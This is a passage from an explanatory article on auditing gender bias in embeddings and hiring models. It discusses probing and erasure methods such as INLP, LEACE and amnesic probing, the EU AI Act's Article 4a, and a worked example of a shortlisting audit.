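Some of the clustering may reflect subject matter. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training_camp", so an algorithm could separate them by telling clothing and childcare from sport. The results for professions are more informative, because there the stereotype is the concern. The correlation between a profession's original lean and its number of male-leaning neighbours fell from 0.747 before hard debiasing to 0.606 after it. How closely the clusters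 match the labels also varies between embeddings, and the match was much weaker in Wang and colleagues' test of hard-debiased GloVe.

These tests need the original vectors because the labels come from them. Someone with only the debiased embedding could still find two clusters and guess what they mean by reading the words in them. This would not work for vectors that represent job applicants, because the clusters would contain no words.

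### Internal measures and behavior

A stereotype that an auditor can recover from the vectors does not necessarily affect what a program does with them. Orgad and colleagues compared bias in the vectors with biased behavior across many training runs of RoBERTa. They measured bias in the vectors with compression (how much a probe shortens the description of the gender labels) and CEAT (the version of WEAT for models whose vectors depend on context), then calculated how much of the variation in biased behavior each measure explained. They repeated the analysis after retraining only the final layer on the original, unbalanced data.

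| Share of variation explained | Compression | CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, stereotype gap | 82% | 25% |
| Same, final layer retrained | 71% | under 1% |
| Occupations, gap correlation | 5% | 4% |
| Same, final layer retrained | 30% | 5% |

The stereotype gap is how much better the system resolves pronouns when the answer fits the stereotype than when it doesn't. The gap correlation is the correlation, across occupations, between the gender gap and the share of women.

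Compression is clearly the better guide for coreference. For occupations, it explained almost nothing until the researchers retrained the final layer, because some models had only been debiased superficially. Their final layers had learned to treat men and women more equally, but their vectors still revealed gender. In one experiment, the researchers left RoBERTa itself unchanged and trained only a final layer on balanced data. This lowered the gap correlation to 0.15, but anyone who trained another program on the vectors would have started with all the original gender information.

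Retraining the final layer on ordinary data is a useful audit test. It restored most of the bias in the model trained on subsampled biographies.

Compression did not fully predict the gap correlation. After retraining, the scrubbed model had a gap correlation of 0.71, practically the same as the subsampled model's, although its compression was less than half as high. Orgad and colleagues also note that they measured compression on the same data as the behavior, while CEAT uses general word lists. This may explain part of the difference between the two measures, and suggests that auditors should probe vectors of the kind of text the system will process.

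### Probes that use the wrong features

A probe may also succeed by using a feature that is merely correlated with gender, even when that feature doesn't improve its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues proved this for linear probes trained to maximize the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest case.

For example, suppose two women have the vectors (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two men have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first number encodes gender and the second encodes profession. A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four people correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies all four correctly, with a margin of √2, or about 1.41. Training selects the second probe because its margin is larger, even though including profession doesn't improve accuracy.

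If someone then projects out the second probe's direction, as INLP would, the profession number changes from *x*₂ to

$$x_2' = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{2}$$

A hiring model that used only the second number, and so ignored gender, now gives gender as much weight as profession. The probe was a poor detector and a poor guide to removal because it partly measured profession.

To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to rely on it. Removing the concept should not have affected them, but INLP damaged them too, for instance on an inference task where the concept was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never".

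Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On synthetic text, the researchers could add or remove the concept and measure how the classifier's predictions changed. In one setting, when accuracy first began to drop, a common signal to stop INLP, changing the concept shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP began.

Correlation also makes a moderate probe score hard to interpret. If gender matches profession for 80% of people, a probe can reach 80% accuracy on vectors that contain profession and no other trace of gender. Vectors that do contain separate gender features can give the same score. Kumar and colleagues found this ambiguity when they trained networks to defeat a gender or concept probe. They suggest looking instead at the people who break the correlation, and comparing a classifier *f* with a clean one that cannot use the concept:

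$$\text{spuriousness} = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on these people}}{\text{accuracy of the clean classifier on them}}\,\right|$$

If the classifier labels 60% of the examples correctly and the clean classifier labels 75% correctly, the score is 0.2. Computing the score requires both task labels and attribute labels.

### Erasing a concept to see whether a model uses it

Erasure can also test whether a model relies on a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from a model's vectors and checked whether the model's behavior changed. A model that relied on the property should do worse without it.

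"Amnesic Probing" applied INLP to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Two controls guard against misreading a drop in accuracy. The first removes the same number of random directions, to show how much damage comes from losing dimensions. The second gives the model the correct value of the removed property and retrains the final prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

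| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after | Random control | Property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

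BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any information was removed. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions, so BERT apparently does not use it at this stage. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT relied on the property.

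The evidence that the model uses a property is strongest for broad parts of speech. Removing random directions did little damage, and restoring the part-of-speech information repaired all the damage from removing it, although retraining with the extra information would improve accuracy by three or four points even without any removal. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and random removal was nearly as destructive, so this comparison only weakly supports Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that the model uses these relations.

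Kumar and colleagues object that the method can wrongly indicate that a model uses a concept. Their clean classifiers did not use the concept, yet they got worse after INLP. Removing random directions controls for the number of dimensions lost, but those directions probably carry less task information than a misdirected probe removes. The second control, restoring the concept, is more useful here. If erasing gender from a hiring model's vectors also erased job skills, telling the model each applicant's gender would not restore its accuracy.

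Elazar and colleagues warn against strong causal conclusions because INLP removes only linear information and may also remove correlated properties. They also found that later layers can rebuild what an edit removes. When they erased information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, a probe on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points for erasures in higher layers. An auditor who checks the vectors only at the edited layer could miss this recovery.

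### Labels after erasure

Nearly all of these tests require the auditor to know each person's group. If the edit worked, the auditor can't infer it from the debiased vectors and needs labels from another source.

Bias can be reduced without such labels. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a second network to predict, without seeing the task, whether the main model would get each example right. When that prediction was easy, they assumed the main model was using a shortcut and gave the example less weight. In one model that predicted occupations from biographies, this lowered the gap correlation from 0.82 to 0.64. But they needed gender labels to measure the improvement, which they had only because the biographies contain pronouns.

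The law limits who may hold the labels for some attributes. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) added an Article 4a to the EU's AI Act that covers the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The original Act already gave developers of high-risk systems a similar permission. Article 4a extends it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models, but does not require this wider group to look for bias.

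The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply on top of ordinary data protection law:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or can access them.
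- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The article covers only "special categories" of data. The EU AI Act website's annotated *Article 4a* lists these categories, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or gender. An employer therefore needs the article's permission to compare ethnic groups but not to compare women with men, although ordinary data protection law still applies to that comparison.

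Two of the conditions make outside audits harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop an employer from sending ethnicity labels to an independent auditor. The auditor could design the tests and have the employer run them, but would then have to trust the employer's results. Article 4a does not define "other parties", so it is unclear whether an auditor working under the employer's instructions would count as one. The deletion rule may also prevent a later auditor from repeating a comparison on the same applicants.

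Article 4a already applies, but the main duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools begin on 2 December 2027. According to the amendment's preamble, developers should be able to start correcting bias before then.

### A hiring audit, record by record

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications, half from women and half from men. It turns them into vectors, removes gender with LEACE, and uses a model to shortlist 400 people. What an auditor can check depends on the records the employer provides. Each row of the table adds one record to those above it.

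| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Debiased vectors | Whether a dimension is missing and whether applicants form clusters, but not whether either has to do with gender |
| Gender labels | Whether new probes can recover gender, and how easily |
| Original vectors | How much gender information the edit removed, and what else changed |
| The edit itself | Which direction it deletes, and whether it really produced the vectors supplied |
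| Shortlisting decisions | Whether women and men are shortlisted at different rates |
| Ratings of suitability | Whether the model misses suitable women more often than suitable men |
| The hiring model | Whether its decisions change when the auditor alters an application or erases gender again |

An auditor can conclude less from the first row than it may seem. The missing dimension is the direction the employer deleted if the edit was an orthogonal projection, but generally not if it was an oblique edit such as LEACE. In either case, the auditor needs other records to find out what the deleted direction represented.

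With the edit, the original vectors and the labels, the auditor can check the employer's main claim directly. If *P* is the matrix of the edit and *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average original vectors of women and men, linear guardedness requires

$$P(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0$$

This should hold exactly for the applicants whose data the employer used to fit the edit. The auditor still needs probes to test for nonlinear leakage and for leakage among equally suitable applicants.

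Suppose 150 of 1,000 women (15%) and 250 of 1,000 men (25%) reached the shortlist. The gap of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 100 women and 100 men, the standard error would be 5.6 points, and the same gap would be inconclusive.

If the employer has no gender labels, the auditor might guess gender from first names. If the guesses are right for 90% of each group, the shortlisting rates for presumed women and presumed men would be 16% and 24%. The gap would look like 8 points instead of 10, provided that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the decisions. That assumption could fail, for instance, if names that are hard to classify are more common among immigrants and the model also treats immigrants differently.

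The gap alone does not show what caused it. Suppose independent raters judged 180 of the women and 300 of the men suitable, and the model shortlisted 135 of those women and 225 of those men, or 75% in both cases. The auditor would next ask whether the ratings are fair, which no test of the vectors can show.

If the model recognized suitable women less often, the auditor could look for the cause by erasing gender again with a stronger, nonlinear method and rescoring everyone. The auditor should also rescore them after random edits that change the vectors by a similar amount. If the shortlist changes much more after the gender edit than after the random ones, the model was probably still using gender or something closely correlated with it.

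### The case for auditing decisions

Because the harm to applicants comes from unfair decisions, an auditor might examine the decisions instead of the vectors. Kumar and colleagues favor this when the goal is fair decisions, because the task is better defined and the result is easier to interpret. The auditor can measure a gap in shortlisting rates in one existing system, while a claim that the vectors hide gender must hold for every predictor that anyone might train on them.

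Hiding gender in the vectors may also change decisions very little. Orgad and Belinkov applied INLP to a BERT model they had trained to predict occupations. The typical gap between men and women fell only from 0.136 to 0.131, a change that was not statistically significant. INLP helped more in a test on tweet sentiment, where the corresponding gap between dialect groups fell from 0.267 to 0.196.

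Decisions can also depend on information outside the vectors. In *DeBayes*, Buyl and De Bie (2020) studied systems that predict links between people in a network, for example to recommend friends. Their system combines each person's vector with a separate estimate of how likely each link is. If that estimate reflects men's tendency to link mostly to men, the recommendations can be unfair even when the vectors reveal nothing about gender. Buyl and De Bie therefore consider checking only the vectors insufficient.

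A decision audit covers only one model, one threshold and one set of applicants. When Bower and colleagues flagged half of the defendants in their criminal-justice data as risky, the racial gap in false alarms reversed. Orgad and colleagues also showed that a model that passes an audit can become biased again when someone retrains its final layer. Probing the vectors can give some warning of this.

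The owner of a model may also try to mislead the auditor. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, consider an auditor who submits test cases to a model and estimates the largest difference in average decisions between any two groups. The owner follows the auditor's estimate and changes some answers to make the difference look smaller. The paper's method still works if the chance of a false answer stays below one half. An auditor of a hiring system can also guard against false answers by comparing them with the decisions real applicants received.

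An employer with one shortlisting system gets more direct evidence from the system's decisions than from tests of the vectors, which mainly help explain a gap or anticipate what retraining might do. A company that publishes debiased vectors for others to use has no decisions to audit yet. It can train a few likely applications and measure their gaps, but it has to rely on probes for uses it has not foreseen.
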